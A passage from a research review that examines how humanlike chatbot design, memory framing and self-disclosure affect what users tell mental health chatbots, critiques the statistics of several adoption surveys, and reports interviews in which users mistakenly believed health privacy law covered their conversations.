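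People who talked about their feelings felt better, more optimistic and better understood than people who talked about their schedules. They benefited and disclosed as much when they believed their partner was a chatbot as when they believed it was a person. The sample was 98 people, according to *Replika in the Metaverse*, an article on empathy in companion chatbots. With about 49 people for each kind of partner, the experiment could easily have missed a difference smaller than half a standard deviation. However, the dissertation by Ho (2018) reports that disclosure behaviour and later well-being did depend on the partner. The evidence for equal effects is therefore best for how people felt immediately afterwards.

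*Digital Confessions* reports a larger experiment in which 286 people talked to a chatbot or a human, with either low or high empathy. It also found no difference between the chatbot and human groups in how intimate people rated their own disclosures.

*Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment by Gabriella Warren-Smith, Guy Laban and colleagues. Each of 22 adults talked to two chatbots that followed the same script about health, work, social life and personal goals. The researchers introduced one as "Chatbot D12" and the other as "Sam", a human research assistant. Participants wrote longer answers to Sam, felt they had disclosed more, and found the conversation more comforting. They also rated Sam as more capable of feeling and acting.

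Most participants suspected that Sam was a chatbot too, so the introduction had an effect even on people who doubted it. But they did not trust Sam significantly more, and they rated D12 as slightly friendlier. Laban said the effects were not dramatic. All 22 participants met both versions, so some may have guessed which one was supposed to do better. The researchers acknowledge that participants may have wanted to meet expectations.

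Courtesy could also explain the longer answers, since a two-word reply seems rude if a person might read it. Nass's theory predicts this kind of politeness, which does not require people to trust Sam or to tell Sam anything they would hide from D12.

### Words written and fear felt

In the 2014 experiment with the virtual interviewer, participants who believed a person controlled the interviewer were more afraid of being judged. This does not necessarily contradict the result for Sam, because Gratch and colleagues measured fear, whereas Warren-Smith and colleagues counted words. A person can write more to a human listener and still be more careful about what to include. Participants' answers to D12 were shorter but more emotional, which fits this explanation, although an emotional answer does not necessarily reveal anything private.

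Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025), in *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, measured both what people wrote and how comfortable they felt. They asked 127 American adults to have two conversations with a chatbot about a day apart, one about hobbies and tastes and the other about loneliness and painful losses. The researchers wrote the questions in advance, and the language model GPT-4o wrote short acknowledgements of the answers.

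For half the participants, the chatbot introduced itself as a "friendly stranger" that would not remember them and so would not judge them. For the others, it was a "friendly companion" that would remember what they shared and get to know them. Their first conversation also stayed on screen during the second. Both versions were polite and warm, so the experiment tested the effect of the chatbot's memory, one of the more powerful humanlike features in today's general-purpose chatbots.

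When asked about loneliness, participants were more comfortable with the chatbot that promised to forget (5.98 against 5.54 on a seven-point scale). They also wrote more to it (86 words against 73), but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10). Honesty ratings did not differ, but they were above 6 out of 7 in both groups, which left little room for either version to raise them.

Word count is also a poor measure of intimacy. Participants wrote an average of 75 words about hobbies and 80 about loneliness, and a person can disclose something as private as a divorce in one line. People who thought chatbots were more intelligent enjoyed the conversations more, felt closer to the chatbot and wanted to continue, but they wrote about seven fewer words for each additional point on the perceived intelligence scale.

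Attitudes and disclosure also diverged in *Alter egos alter engagement*, an experiment with chatbots for well-being. A perspective-taking exercise led participants to write more and disclose deeper thoughts than a control group did, but it also left them more sceptical, and their willingness to engage with such chatbots rose less.

### The first conversation and later ones

In the experiment by Cox and colleagues, the order of the topics changed the result. Half the participants discussed loneliness on the first day, and the other half discussed it on the second, after a conversation about hobbies. The table shows each group's average ratings, out of seven, for the conversation about loneliness.

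| Rating | Day one, promised to forget | Day one, promised to remember | Day two, promised to forget | Day two, promised to remember |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 5.92 | 5.20 | 6.04 | 5.87 |
| Enjoyment | 5.09 | 4.88 | 4.77 | 5.70 |
| Desire to continue | 4.73 | 4.66 | 4.27 | 5.24 |

On day one the only significant difference was that participants felt more comfortable with the chatbot that promised to forget. By day two this difference had disappeared, and participants got more enjoyment from the chatbot that remembered and were keener to continue with it. One said that "safe/easy" topics such as books had made it possible to open up later. Another, whom the chatbot had asked about loneliness first, said they would have shared more if it had started with less personal questions.

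These results match social penetration theory, which holds that people move from superficial to intimate subjects as they get to know each other. A promise to remember may seem intrusive from a new acquaintance but friendly from a familiar one. However, each cell of the table represents only about 32 people, and each conversation lasted about four minutes, so the finding needs to be replicated.

The best evidence over a longer period comes from an experiment that Lee and colleagues published in 2020 and Lee included in a 2021 dissertation, *Designing Conversational Agents to Promote Self-Disclosure and Behavior Change*. For three weeks, 47 university students talked to a mostly scripted chatbot on Facebook Messenger for about seven to ten minutes a day. Every student answered diary-style questions about mood and events. Every second day the chatbot also asked two sensitive questions, such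 as whether the student had ever experienced abuse or how they would prefer to die. Students could refuse to answer.

Two of the three groups also had small talk with the chatbot, which told one group a little about "its" life in general terms and the other about its feelings and thoughts in detail. Lee took the chatbot's stories from a human counsellor's background and told the students so. The idea was reciprocity, the social rule that a person who hears something personal should offer something personal in return.

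| Group | Trust, week one to week three | Intimacy, week one to week three |
|---|---|---|
| No small talk (16 students) | 4.8 to 5.31 | 4.43 to 4.75 |
| Small talk with a little self-disclosure (15) | 5.6 to 6.0 | 4.38 to 5.13 |
| Small talk with detailed self-disclosure (16) | 6.0 to 6.3 | 4.93 to 5.87 |

Students wrote the longest replies to the sensitive questions when the chatbot had disclosed the most, and the shortest when it had disclosed nothing. Both groups with small talk also described their feelings in more depth than the group without it. The groups disclosed about equally in the first week and a gap grew after about day eleven, so a one-session experiment would not have shown it.

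The two groups with small talk already trusted the chatbot more at the end of the first week, before the gap in disclosure opened, as one would expect if trust leads to disclosure. However, Lee measured trust only twice, and it did not rise significantly within any group.

Small talk may have mattered as much as the chatbot's stories. In the group without small talk, the chatbot just went from question to question, which one student compared to filling in a survey every day. Only the comparison between the two groups with small talk isolates the effect of how much the chatbot disclosed. In that comparison, more detailed stories led to longer answers to sensitive questions, but the answers were not significantly deeper. In the diary questions, all groups described their feelings in less depth later in the experiment.

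Students in all three groups also said they could speak freely because the chatbot was not human. One answered a question about sex only for that reason, despite knowing that researchers might read the answer. But another student, who had heard the detailed stories, felt a responsibility to answer the chatbot's questions seriously. In the same conversation, people may feel less shame because the listener is a machine and still feel that they owe it an answer because it behaves like a person.

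### When a chatbot claims to have suffered too

People do not always disclose more when a chatbot discloses something about itself. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* reviews research on machine self-disclosure and finds mixed results, including one case where even deep self-disclosure by a chatbot failed to create intimacy.

Shan (2025) tested this in a mental health setting for *Designing Mental Health Chatbots*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology. The 94 participants imagined being a student at risk of expulsion and talked to one of three scripted chatbots. One disclosed nothing, one mentioned facts such as how common academic stress is, and one claimed feelings and experiences of its own, such as "I've felt that disconnection too". Participants did not type answers to the chatbot's questions, but rated how willing they would be to answer each one.

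Neither those ratings nor ratings of trust and comfort differed significantly between the chatbots. The one significant result came from comparing answers to a question about chatbots in general, asked beforehand, with answers to a question about this particular chatbot, asked afterwards. Willingness fell by 0.29 points on a five-point scale with the emotional chatbot, but rose by 0.20 with the factual one and by 0.32 with the one that disclosed nothing. Participants apparently found the emotional chatbot less inviting than they had expected a chatbot to be.

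Shan's study deserves much less weight than Lee's experiment because it was a student project that used role play instead of real disclosure. Only 60% of participants correctly identified how their chatbot had behaved. Still, the two results are compatible. Lee's students knew that the stories came from a counsellor and heard them gradually during small talk. Shan's participants used a chatbot that claimed, within minutes, to have felt what they felt.

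In another experiment with students, disclosure by the chatbot did seem to help. In *Self-Disclosing Chatbot*, Park, Park and Seo compared two chatbots that asked the same questions about stress, one of which first shared worries of its own. Students described their sources of stress more concretely to that chatbot, and its assessments agreed more closely with a standard stress questionnaire (0.94 against 0.86, counting scores within one point as agreement). The questions were about academic stress, which students readily discuss with one another.

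In *From Small Talk to Rapport* (2026), people working on a task with a robot disclosed less when the robot disclosed more. The researchers suspect this was because the robot talked about its past conversations with other people. The conversations were fictional, but a listener who repeats what others have confided gives people a good reason to keep quiet. If they are right, a humanlike habit made the privacy risk easier to see.

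### Sensitive questions

Researchers often attribute the conflicting results to how sensitive the topic is. *Talking Like a Human* (Kumar, 2025), also a Delft bachelor's thesis, summarises a review by Papneja and Yadav that covered five experiments on humanlike conversation. Humour, informal language and similar features increased disclosure in shopping and academic services, reduced it when the subject was alcohol use or personal finance, and made no difference in course evaluations. On this account, a friendly tone makes easy questions easier to answer, but it discourages people from answering shameful ones because it reminds them of someone who might judge them.

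Kumar then tested the idea with mental health questions. Fifteen people met a chatbot with emoji, humour, small talk and typing delays, and fifteen met a plain one. They rated how willing they would be to answer questions of low, medium and high sensitivity, but only imagined answering them. Willingness was higher with the humanlike version (3.69 against 2.83 on a five-point scale), and the advantage was at least as large for high-sensitivity questions (3.49 against 2.56) as for low-sensitivity ones (3.76 against 3.02).

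The overall difference had a p-value of 0.040, which was above the stricter threshold of 0.017 that Kumar set to account for multiple tests. Kumar calculated that the experiment needed 204 participants but recruited 30, partly through personal contacts. The humanlike chatbot also adjusted its replies to how willing people were to answer, while the plain one did not, so its attentiveness may have mattered more than its emoji. On its own, this experiment would be very weak evidence against the sensitivity explanation.

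In Lee's experiment, students who had small talk with the chatbot disclosed more deeply when asked about abuse and death than students who did not. In their diaries, they wrote more but did not disclose more deeply. This suggests that a humanlike manner does not always reduce disclosure on sensitive subjects.

People's reactions may depend on why the chatbot is asking. A chatbot that asks about drinking or debt may seem to be assessing the user, as an insurer or a bank would. In a conversation about mental health, people expect the listener to sympathise, and a warm tone may reassure them that they are not being assessed. Kumar suggests something similar. To test this, researchers would need a support chatbot and a loan-approval chatbot to ask the same question about drinking.

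### Faces and wording

Results conflict even when only the chatbot's picture changes. In an experiment with 178 people, which one of its researchers describes for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the chatbot appeared with a photo of a woman, a drawing of a robot or a plain circle, and people disclosed more to the one with the woman's photo. But *From robots to chatbots*, a review, reports a study of a counselling session in which people disclosed less when the chatbot had a visual cue, particularly if it also had an introverted personality. Similarly, an older experiment found that people revealed less to a talking face than to plain text.

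A chatbot's picture may matter less than whether the chatbot behaves as people expect from the picture. In *Different dimensions of anthropomorphic design cues*, a humanlike conversational style increased people's tendency to disclose. The effect depended on appearance, and the tendency was higher when appearance and style matched. A friendly portrait with curt replies could disappoint users more than curt replies alone. Reviewers of Woebot and Wysa had a similar complaint.

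### Less worry in a shop, more with a voice assistant

Findings on privacy concern also conflict. In *Privacy concerns in chatbot interactions* (Ischen, Araujo and colleagues, 2020), about 230 people used a humanlike chatbot, a machine-like chatbot or a website in a commercial setting. People disclosed more to the humanlike chatbot than to the machine-like one. The statistical analysis linked this difference to anthropomorphism and privacy concern. People anthropomorphised the humanlike chatbot more, and those who anthropomorphised more were less concerned about privacy.

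But the humanlike chatbot had no such advantage over the website, which participants anthropomorphised just as much. A website has no name and holds no conversation, so the measure may have captured how pleasant and familiar each version seemed. The three versions did not differ significantly on a separate scale that measured human likeness directly. The machine-like chatbot may have stood out because it was a clumsy way to shop and made people wary.

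Ha, Chen and colleagues found that the direction of the effect depends on how sensitive the information is. They ran two experiments on voice assistants like Apple's and Google's. In the second, the assistant acted as either a "partner" or a "servant". The partner caused more privacy concern than the servant when it needed highly sensitive information, but people felt more secure with the partner when the information was less sensitive.

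The privacy calculus can explain this. A partner has a relationship with the user, so people expect it to remember and perhaps to have opinions. That is harmless when the subject is music, but for a diagnosis, a servant that does the task and forgets it is safer.

*Alexa, it is creeping over me* (2023) reports three experiments in which an assistant cast as a servant caused more concern than one cast as a partner, so the effect of these roles is far from settled. Because both roles are human, experiments that compare them cannot establish whether resembling a person at all makes people worry.

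In *Hey Google, Can I Ask You Something in Private?*, participants asked Google Assistant for health information by voice or by text. Among people with less privacy concern, speaking improved attitudes to the assistant by increasing social presence, but only when the information was not very sensitive.

Humanlike cues can also affect different worries in different ways. Voorveld and Araujo's *How Social Cues in Virtual Assistants Influence Concerns and Persuasion*, an experiment with 180 people, found that a human name made people less concerned about their autonomy, meaning their freedom to make their own choices. A recommendation spoken by a smart speaker made people more concerned about security than one they read on a screen or heard from a phone. Both a name and a voice are humanlike cues, but a speaker in the living room also reminds people that a microphone is on. A questionnaire that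 combined the two worries into one score could show no change.

The social presence of messaging services made users feel watched in experiments by Sohn, which Li and colleagues cite although their own results point the other way. Cox and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a chatbot that referred to what users had told it in previous sessions was more engaging but also raised more privacy concern. In their own 2025 experiment, some people who talked to the chatbot that promised to remember kept their answers vague or left out names.

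The participants who felt more comfortable with the forgetful chatbot were relying on a promise that was only partly true. The chatbot did not refer back to the first conversation, but the researchers recorded everything people typed. They used the recordings to fix faults and count words, and did not read them. The participants' comfort came from how the chatbot described itself.

### Disclosing more without worrying less

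Other evidence does not support generalizing Ischen and colleagues' result to mean that anything that lowers privacy concern raises disclosure. In the survey model by Li and colleagues, privacy concern was linked to the intention to disclose only through trust. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) cites several studies in which humanlike cues and empathetic replies increased disclosure even among people who were otherwise careful about privacy.

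The experiments on disclosure kept the privacy risk the same for everyone, so they cannot show whether people let their guard down, as one person told Cao and colleagues, or judged the risk worth taking. The experiments on voice assistants varied how sensitive the information was, but they measured worry and attitudes in brief encounters with people who were not seeking help.

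## Do humanlikeness and privacy concern predict willingness to use?

The experiments on disclosure studied people who had already agreed to talk to a chatbot. To study whether people would choose to start, researchers have mostly used questionnaires. Five surveys published between 2024 and 2026 asked people about AI tools for mental health or well-being. Two measured both perceived humanlikeness and privacy concern, one measured only privacy concern, and two measured neither but help explain the other surveys' results.

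### Who answered and what they were judging

*Determinants of rural middle school students’ adoption of AI chatbots* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 317 pupils in grades 7 to 12 at rural schools in Zhoukou, a city in central China. The team, which is not the one that tested triage chatbots, reached some pupils through parent–teacher groups on the messaging app WeChat and questioned the rest at school. The pupils watched a video about mental health chatbots but did not try one. The survey's model combined usefulness, ease, social influence and enjoyment, all from UTAUT2, with perceived risk and perceived anthropomorphism. All three statements about risk concerned personal information, so "perceived risk" here means privacy concern.

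Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Study on the Factors Associated with College Students’ Intention to Use*, added accessibility, anthropomorphism, empathy, trust and privacy concern to the technology acceptance model. Over four days in April 2026, they collected 375 usable responses from college students across China, starting with their own WeChat contacts. The questionnaire named no product and used both "generative artificial intelligence" and "AI psychological counseling tools", so some students may have had a purpose-built app in mind and others a general assistant. The researchers did not ask whether students had used either.

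*The conflict between need and fear* (Zhu, 2026) surveyed 612 Chinese university students in spring 2025 after they read about an imaginary "AI Emotion Regulation Assistant" that would judge their emotional state from their voice, heart rate or self-reports and compose soothing music. Students would not converse with this tool as they would with a chatbot, so the survey bears on privacy but not on humanlikeness.

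In *Factors influencing perceived benefits and behavioral intention to use mental health chatbots*, Naji, Yuan and colleagues (2025) questioned 351 professionals in Malaysia, mostly engineers, teachers and accountants. Participants had to have used mental health chatbots or health apps, or be interested in them. The study combined UTAUT with the theory of planned behaviour, which explains people's intentions by their attitudes, the social pressure they feel and their sense of control.

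Only one of the surveys was limited to people who had used such a chatbot. Yang, Tavares and Oliveira (2024), in *A New Research Model for Artificial Intelligence–Based Well-Being Chatbot Engagement*, recruited 256 users of well-being chatbots through Chinese social media in 2023. Their model combines trust with ideas from two theories, one of behaviour that stresses feelings and habit and one of how innovations spread.

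The table gives each survey's coefficients (β) for intention to use the tool. It also gives the raw correlation (r), which does not control for other variables, where the paper reports one. Links marked "n.s." were not statistically significant.

| Survey | Humanlikeness | Privacy concern | Trust | Usefulness or benefit | Variation in intention explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 317 rural pupils, China | β 0.176, r 0.467 | β −0.154, r 0.041 | not measured | β 0.261, r 0.496 | about 37% |
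| Fan and colleagues, 375 college students, China | β 0.282 (all indirect), r 0.450 | β −0.228 (−0.086 direct), r −0.223 | β 0.677 (0.601 direct), r 0.730 | β 0.115, r 0.578 | 66% |
| Zhu, 612 university students, China | not measured | β −0.031 n.s., r −0.190 | not measured | β 0.513, r 0.528 | 33% |
| Naji and colleagues, 351 professionals, Malaysia | not measured | not measured | not measured | β 0.107 n.s. | 45% |
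| Yang and colleagues, 256 chatbot users, China | not measured | not measured | β 0.120 n.s. | β 0.110 n.s. | 63% |

The totals for Fan and colleagues are the sums of the direct and indirect paths in their model. The 37% for the pupils is calculated from the paper's correlations and coefficients.

The raw correlations vary much less across surveys than the coefficients do. Usefulness correlates with intention at about 0.5 to 0.6 in all three surveys that report the figure, yet its coefficient ranges from 0.115 to 0.513, because a coefficient depends on the other predictors in the model. Zhu's model included little that overlapped with usefulness, so the coefficient for usefulness was almost as large as its correlation. In Fan and colleagues' model, trust correlated with usefulness at 0.67 and received most of the weight. The difference in coefficients therefore doesn't show that usefulness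 matters four times as much to one group of Chinese students as to another.

### Humanlikeness

In both surveys that measured humanlikeness, people who saw the tool as more humanlike were more willing to use it. Among the rural pupils, those who rated humanlikeness one point higher on the five-point scale rated their willingness 0.20 points higher, with the other measures held equal. This is a modest difference, smaller than those for usefulness and ease of use.

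The pupils rated three statements: that talking to the chatbot was like talking to a real human being, that it could socialize like a human and had its own consciousness, and that talking to it made them feel warm. These ratings were combined into a single score, so it is unclear whether only the impression of friendliness mattered, as it did in the triage experiment.

Fan and colleagues modelled a chain like the one that defenders of humanlike design propose. Anthropomorphism led to perceived empathy (0.591), empathy to trust (0.703) and trust to intention (0.601). Multiplying these gives an indirect effect of anthropomorphism on intention of 0.250. A longer route, in which trust raised intention by making the tool seem more useful, added 0.032.

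The model had no direct path from anthropomorphism to intention, so the survey could not test whether anthropomorphism affects intention only through empathy and trust. The correlations suggest that it also has an effect by some other route. The model's paths, together with the small correlations between its starting factors, imply a correlation of about 0.32 between anthropomorphism and intention, but the actual one was 0.45. However, Liu and Tao tested a direct link and found none. Li and colleagues did not measure trust, so the 0.176 for the pupils may include an effect of trust.

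The pupils had all watched an introduction meant to give them the same understanding of the chatbot, so differences in how human they rated it came largely from the pupils themselves. The coefficient therefore means that pupils who were more inclined to see the chatbot as a person were also more inclined to use it. This does not show that adding a face or a name would persuade the others. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues did vary the design in their experiment, and the more humanlike chatbot was not trusted more on average.

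Li and colleagues also write that willingness falls again when a chatbot becomes too humanlike, but they cite another study for this and did not test it themselves.

### Privacy concern

Among the pupils, privacy concern had almost no raw correlation with willingness to use the chatbot (0.041), so worried pupils were about as willing to use it as unworried ones. Privacy concern nevertheless had a coefficient of −0.154, which on its own would suggest that it deters use.

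Both figures are correct. Pupils who worried more about privacy also found the chatbot more useful (r = 0.256), easier to use (0.245) and more humanlike (0.250), and all three were associated with greater willingness to use it. Multiplying each correlation by that factor's coefficient and summing the products gives about +0.195. Adding the direct path of −0.154 leaves 0.041. The negative coefficient means that, of two pupils who think equally well of the chatbot, the one who worries more tends to be less willing to use it.

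That is the right comparison for the privacy calculus, but it does little to help a school predict who will use the chatbot, because pupils who worry more about privacy will also tend to see more value in it.

Li and colleagues found that the link between privacy concern and willingness to use differed by grade. In grade 7, each extra point of concern went with willingness 0.41 points lower, while in grade 11 it went with willingness about 0.29 points higher. They suggest that pupils facing decisive choices about their schooling need help so badly that privacy matters less to them. But there were only 42 pupils in grade 7 and 50 in grade 11, and the differences between the grades, tested together, were not significant (p = 0.071).

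The results for the college students are more consistent. Privacy concern had a direct path of −0.086 to intention, an indirect path of −0.126 through trust, and another of −0.016 through trust and usefulness. More than half of the total effect of −0.228 therefore ran through trust, much as in Liu and Tao's survey. The trust scale measured whether students found the AI credible, accurate and reliable. Students who worried about their data were thus less inclined to believe the program's advice, although data handling and the quality of advice are logically separate. Neither Fan and colleagues nor any of the others measured trust in the provider, which is most obviously what worries about data concern.

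Zhu asked whether privacy concern stops people from seeking help when they need it. Students answered the PHQ-8, a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 24, and averaged 6.07. Students with higher scores were more willing to use the music tool (β = 0.128), but the link was weaker among those more concerned about privacy (interaction β = −0.086, p = 0.015). Among students with low concern, a depression score ten points higher went with a willingness rating 0.41 points higher on a five-point scale. Among students with high concern, the difference was 0.10 points and could have been chance.

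In Zhu's results, privacy concern seems to weaken the link between depression and willingness to use a chatbot. If students simply subtracted their concern from the expected benefit, it would lower willingness by the same amount at every level of depression. One concern in the survey was that mental health data "could be disclosed to the university or third parties", which would put a depressed student at more risk than a cheerful one.

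However, the paper's figures are inconsistent. Privacy concern was almost uncorrelated with depression (0.006) and with usefulness (−0.004), and gender and subject of study had coefficients near zero. The coefficient for privacy concern should therefore be close to its raw correlation of −0.190, but the paper gives −0.031. Similarly, the coefficient for depression should be about 0.3, but the paper gives 0.128. One of the two tables must contain an error, so the size of the direct link is unknown. The effect of the combination is also small, adding 0.7 percentage points to the variation that the model explains. Zhu concludes that depression goes with greater sensitivity about privacy, but the correlation of 0.006 contradicts this.

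Privacy concern thus tends to lower willingness slightly when other opinions of the tool are equal. In all three surveys, average privacy concern was above the midpoint of the scale (3.83, 3.69 and 3.41 out of 5), and average willingness was slightly above it (3.41, 3.38 and 3.36).

Unlike the triage experiment, the surveys do not suggest that people who find a chatbot more humanlike worry less about privacy. Among the college students, anthropomorphism and privacy concern were unrelated (r = −0.02), and the rural pupils who found the chatbot more humanlike worried more.

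### Expected benefit and the Malaysian professionals

Under the privacy calculus, people who expect more benefit should be more willing to use a chatbot. Naji and colleagues found that perceived benefits did not significantly predict intention to use one (path coefficient 0.107, p = 0.464), and concluded that trust, privacy and credibility may matter more to professionals.

The result doesn't fit well with a simple weighing of benefits against risks, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. A coefficient of 0.107 with a p-value of 0.464 implies a standard error of about 0.15, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.18 to 0.39. That range includes the coefficients for usefulness among the rural pupils and the college students. The survey was too imprecise to distinguish no effect from a fairly large one. The paper also reports a coefficient of 0.082 (p = 0.529), possibly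 because the researchers reran the analysis without the weakest questions, and it leads to the same conclusion.

The sample size is also in doubt. The paper reports 351 respondents, but several of its percentages are impossible with that number. For example, no whole number of people out of 351 comes to 38.3% or 27.5%. All the percentages that describe the respondents fit a sample of 120. If some of the analysis rests on 120 people, that would help explain the imprecision.

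The path from perceived benefits to intention (0.107) may also be small because of what else was in the model. The model explained 45% of the variation in intention, which a path that small cannot have produced. Other predictors must explain most of it, most likely attitude towards chatbots, which was closely related to intention. People who like the idea of chatbots will usually also think them beneficial, so when a model includes both, the variation they share may be attributed to either.

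In the other half of the model, Naji and colleagues report a very strong path (0.793) from a combined score for usefulness, ease, social influence and supporting conditions to perceived benefits. But expecting a tool to be useful is nearly the same as expecting it to bring benefits. The questions in the combined score also did not fit together well, and many of those on ease and supporting conditions fell below the usual standard.

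Recruitment may also have affected the result. Only people with experience of such tools or an interest in them could take part, so most probably saw some benefit already, and views of the benefits that hardly vary between participants cannot predict much. Naji and colleagues had no separate scale for privacy or trust, so they could not directly test the suggestion that these matter more.

### Trust and continued engagement

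Fan and colleagues found that trust was by far the strongest predictor of intention (0.601). In Yang and colleagues' survey of actual users, trust did not significantly predict intention (0.120), but it did predict what they call engagement behaviour (0.253), as did habit (0.154) and, most strongly, intention (0.464). Including the small path through intention, the total effect of trust on engagement behaviour is about 0.31.

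Trust may determine whether newcomers start using a chatbot but, among existing users, have more to do with how they use it. This is plausible because someone who distrusts chatbots altogether would not be in a sample of users. But the two surveys may disagree less than their coefficients suggest. Both papers report HTMT, which estimates how strongly two scales would correlate if the questions measured them without error. For trust and intention, it was 0.84 among the students and 0.76 among the users. Yang and colleagues included seven predictors of intention in their model, many of them closely related to trust, and the association with intention was split among them.

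The surveys also disagree on the remaining factors. Enjoyment did not independently predict willingness among the rural pupils (β = −0.052), and Li and colleagues suggest that pupils care more about practical help than fun. But enjoyment correlated with willingness at 0.357, and it added no predictive power because pupils who expected to enjoy the chatbot also found it useful and humanlike. Among the Chinese users, positive feelings about the chatbot were the strongest predictor of intention (0.201).

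Ease of use was the strongest factor for the pupils (0.281), and access to the service whenever they needed it was the second strongest for the college students (0.334). Complexity made no difference among the users, who had already learned how such chatbots work. Li and colleagues cite a survey of Americans with depression or anxiety in which people who expected a chatbot to be easier to use were less willing to use it. Social influence had a small positive link with willingness to use in both surveys that measured it separately (0.136 and 0.184).

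### One questionnaire, one sitting

In all five surveys, each respondent answered every question in one sitting. Someone who is keen on AI may agree that a chatbot is useful, warm and trustworthy, and that they are likely to use it, without thinking much about each item. The analysis will then show strong paths between these measures. Some people also choose high ratings whatever the question, and the rural pupils' answers look partly like this. Pupils who worried more about their data also tended to expect more fun (r = 0.204), which is hard to explain, but a general habit of agreeing would produce that pattern.

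Three of the teams checked for this with Harman's test, which asks whether a single factor accounts for more than half of the variation in the answers. In Fan and colleagues' data, one factor accounted for 36%. Passing the test rules out only the crudest form of the problem, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot exclude it. Among the students, the index for empathy and trust was 0.83, just under the strict limit of 0.85, above which researchers suspect that two scales measure the same thing.

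Willingness to use a chatbot could also affect how people perceive it. In Fan and colleagues' model, perceived empathy builds trust, and trust makes students willing to use the chatbot. The reverse order, from willingness to trust to perceived empathy, would fit the same correlations about as well, because multiplying the links gives the same product in either direction. Students who have already decided to try a chatbot have a reason to think well of it. Fan and colleagues, Naji and colleagues and Zhu all say that their data cannot establish causes, but the recommendations in these papers mostly assume causal effects. Li and colleagues, for instance, advise developers to add nodding and blinking to make pupils feel more immersed.

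The samples are narrow too. Four of the five come from China, and most respondents are young, educated or both. Researchers recruited them through WeChat groups, social media and personal contacts, which favours people who are comfortable online and interested in the subject. None of the surveys sought a nationally representative sample, unlike Pew and KFF in the United States. Three of the papers study students or pupils in general, most of whom may never seek help from an AI. Zhu measured depression and Fan and colleagues asked about past counselling, but no survey compared its results with those of people in treatment.

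### Intention, reported use and recorded use

Four of the surveys measured only intention, and in at least two of them most respondents had never tried what they were judging. Yang and colleagues also asked users about their engagement, but in the same self-report questionnaire as everything else. On the seven-point scale, average intention was 4.58 and average engagement 4.57, and the index for the two was 0.897, just below the looser limit of 0.90. Users seem to have answered the two sets of questions as if they were one. The path from trust to engagement may therefore link trust only to another favourable opinion.

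Yang and colleagues also cite an analysis of mental health apps in which, on average, 3.9% of users were still using them after 15 days. None of the surveys tried to predict which users would continue. In the study of the Ash app, which counted sessions, higher ratings did not always go with more use.

For *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025), Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues asked 89 people in the summer of 2024 to spend at least ten minutes a day for five weeks talking to a general-purpose or companion chatbot (ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi) about personal matters, such as stress at work or trouble in a relationship. Another 60 people carried on as usual. The researchers balanced the groups for gender, earlier use of AI and mental health conditions, and surveyed everyone each week.

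Among those who talked to a chatbot every day, attachment to it rose by 33 percentage points and perceived empathy by 26, relative to the comparison group. They also became more comfortable with asking AI for personal help. In this experiment, use increased perceived empathy, whereas the survey models assume that perceived empathy increases use. Both may happen, since a person who senses some empathy may trust the chatbot and talk to it more, and then sense more empathy. Researchers who fit the survey models to a single questionnaire would attribute the whole relationship to the effect of empathy on use.

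The study cannot replace the surveys, because it did not measure adoption. Participants used the chatbot because the researchers asked them to and paid them up to $115 for the daily users and $50 for the others. About a quarter of participants dropped out, and if they were the ones who liked the chatbot least, the reported increases are too large.

The study also provides little evidence about privacy. The researchers could read every conversation, reminded participants of this and told them to leave out anything that would identify them. The weekly questions covered empathy, dependence, loneliness-related attitudes and motives for use, but not privacy concern. To find out whether privacy concern keeps people away, researchers would have to measure that concern when people first install an app and then follow their recorded use for months.

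## Do users' beliefs about privacy match what happens to their data?

Surveys of privacy concern measure how much people worry, but not whether their worries are accurate. In the privacy calculus, someone who wrongly thinks the law keeps a chatbot conversation secret will underestimate the risk, while someone who thinks the company sells every message may overestimate it.

### What 21 users believed

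*Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (Kwesi, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports on interviews conducted in August and September 2024 with 21 American adults who used a chatbot for mental health support at least once a month. Fourteen participants used ChatGPT. Most of the others used assistants such as Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot or Pi, and two used the companion app Replika. The researchers left the word "privacy" out of the recruitment materials and raised the subject only partway through each interview.

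Seven participants believed that HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, or similar rules protected what they told the chatbot. One reasoned that a program with a database of research must also follow the laws that go with it. Another had always signed confidentiality papers with therapists and assumed that clicking to accept ChatGPT's terms had the same effect. Seventeen had only a vague idea of how companies stored or used their conversations, and 13 said they never read privacy policies.

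Kwesi and colleagues argue that participants mistook humanlike empathy for humanlike accountability, but the participant quotations in their paper support this only in part. Those who expected legal protection cited the sensitivity of the information or their experience with therapists, and none of those quoted mentioned the chatbot's warmth. They might have made the same mistake about a curt chatbot. Better evidence for a link with empathy comes from a participant in Cao's later interviews, who assumed that the makers of an empathetic app would take more care with data.

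Thirteen participants worried that employers, insurers or other outsiders might get hold of their conversations. One feared this would hurt her job applications, and another feared that a lender might turn her down. Five participants worried about hackers. Those who thought of hackers often left out identifying details, while those who thought of employers or insurers felt a more general anxiety and seldom protected themselves.

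Some users could not see why anyone would want to know about their feelings. One man found it reassuring that ChatGPT did not have his financial information. Another talked to a chatbot about his weight, which he did not want to burden his wife with, but said that hacking would alarm him mainly if it involved a credit card or his children. He thought a hacker would find his data dull. Kwesi and colleagues call this "intangible vulnerability", meaning that people recognise a disclosure as personal but cannot picture how someone could use it against them.

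Ten participants took precautions. A woman over 65 asked the chatbot to treat her troubles as those of a character in a book, and others left out names and dates. The other 11 took none. Five thought precautions were pointless, five liked the idea that their data might help others, and seven accepted a possible harm later in return for relief now (some gave more than one reason). No one wanted to stop using the chatbot.

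Changing a name in a story protects users less than it seems to, because the company can still connect the conversation to their account and internet address. The interviews cannot establish how common these beliefs are among users in general, and the researchers had no logs to check what participants had typed. But seven of the 21 participants made the mistake about HIPAA, which is enough to show that it is not rare.

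### When HIPAA applies

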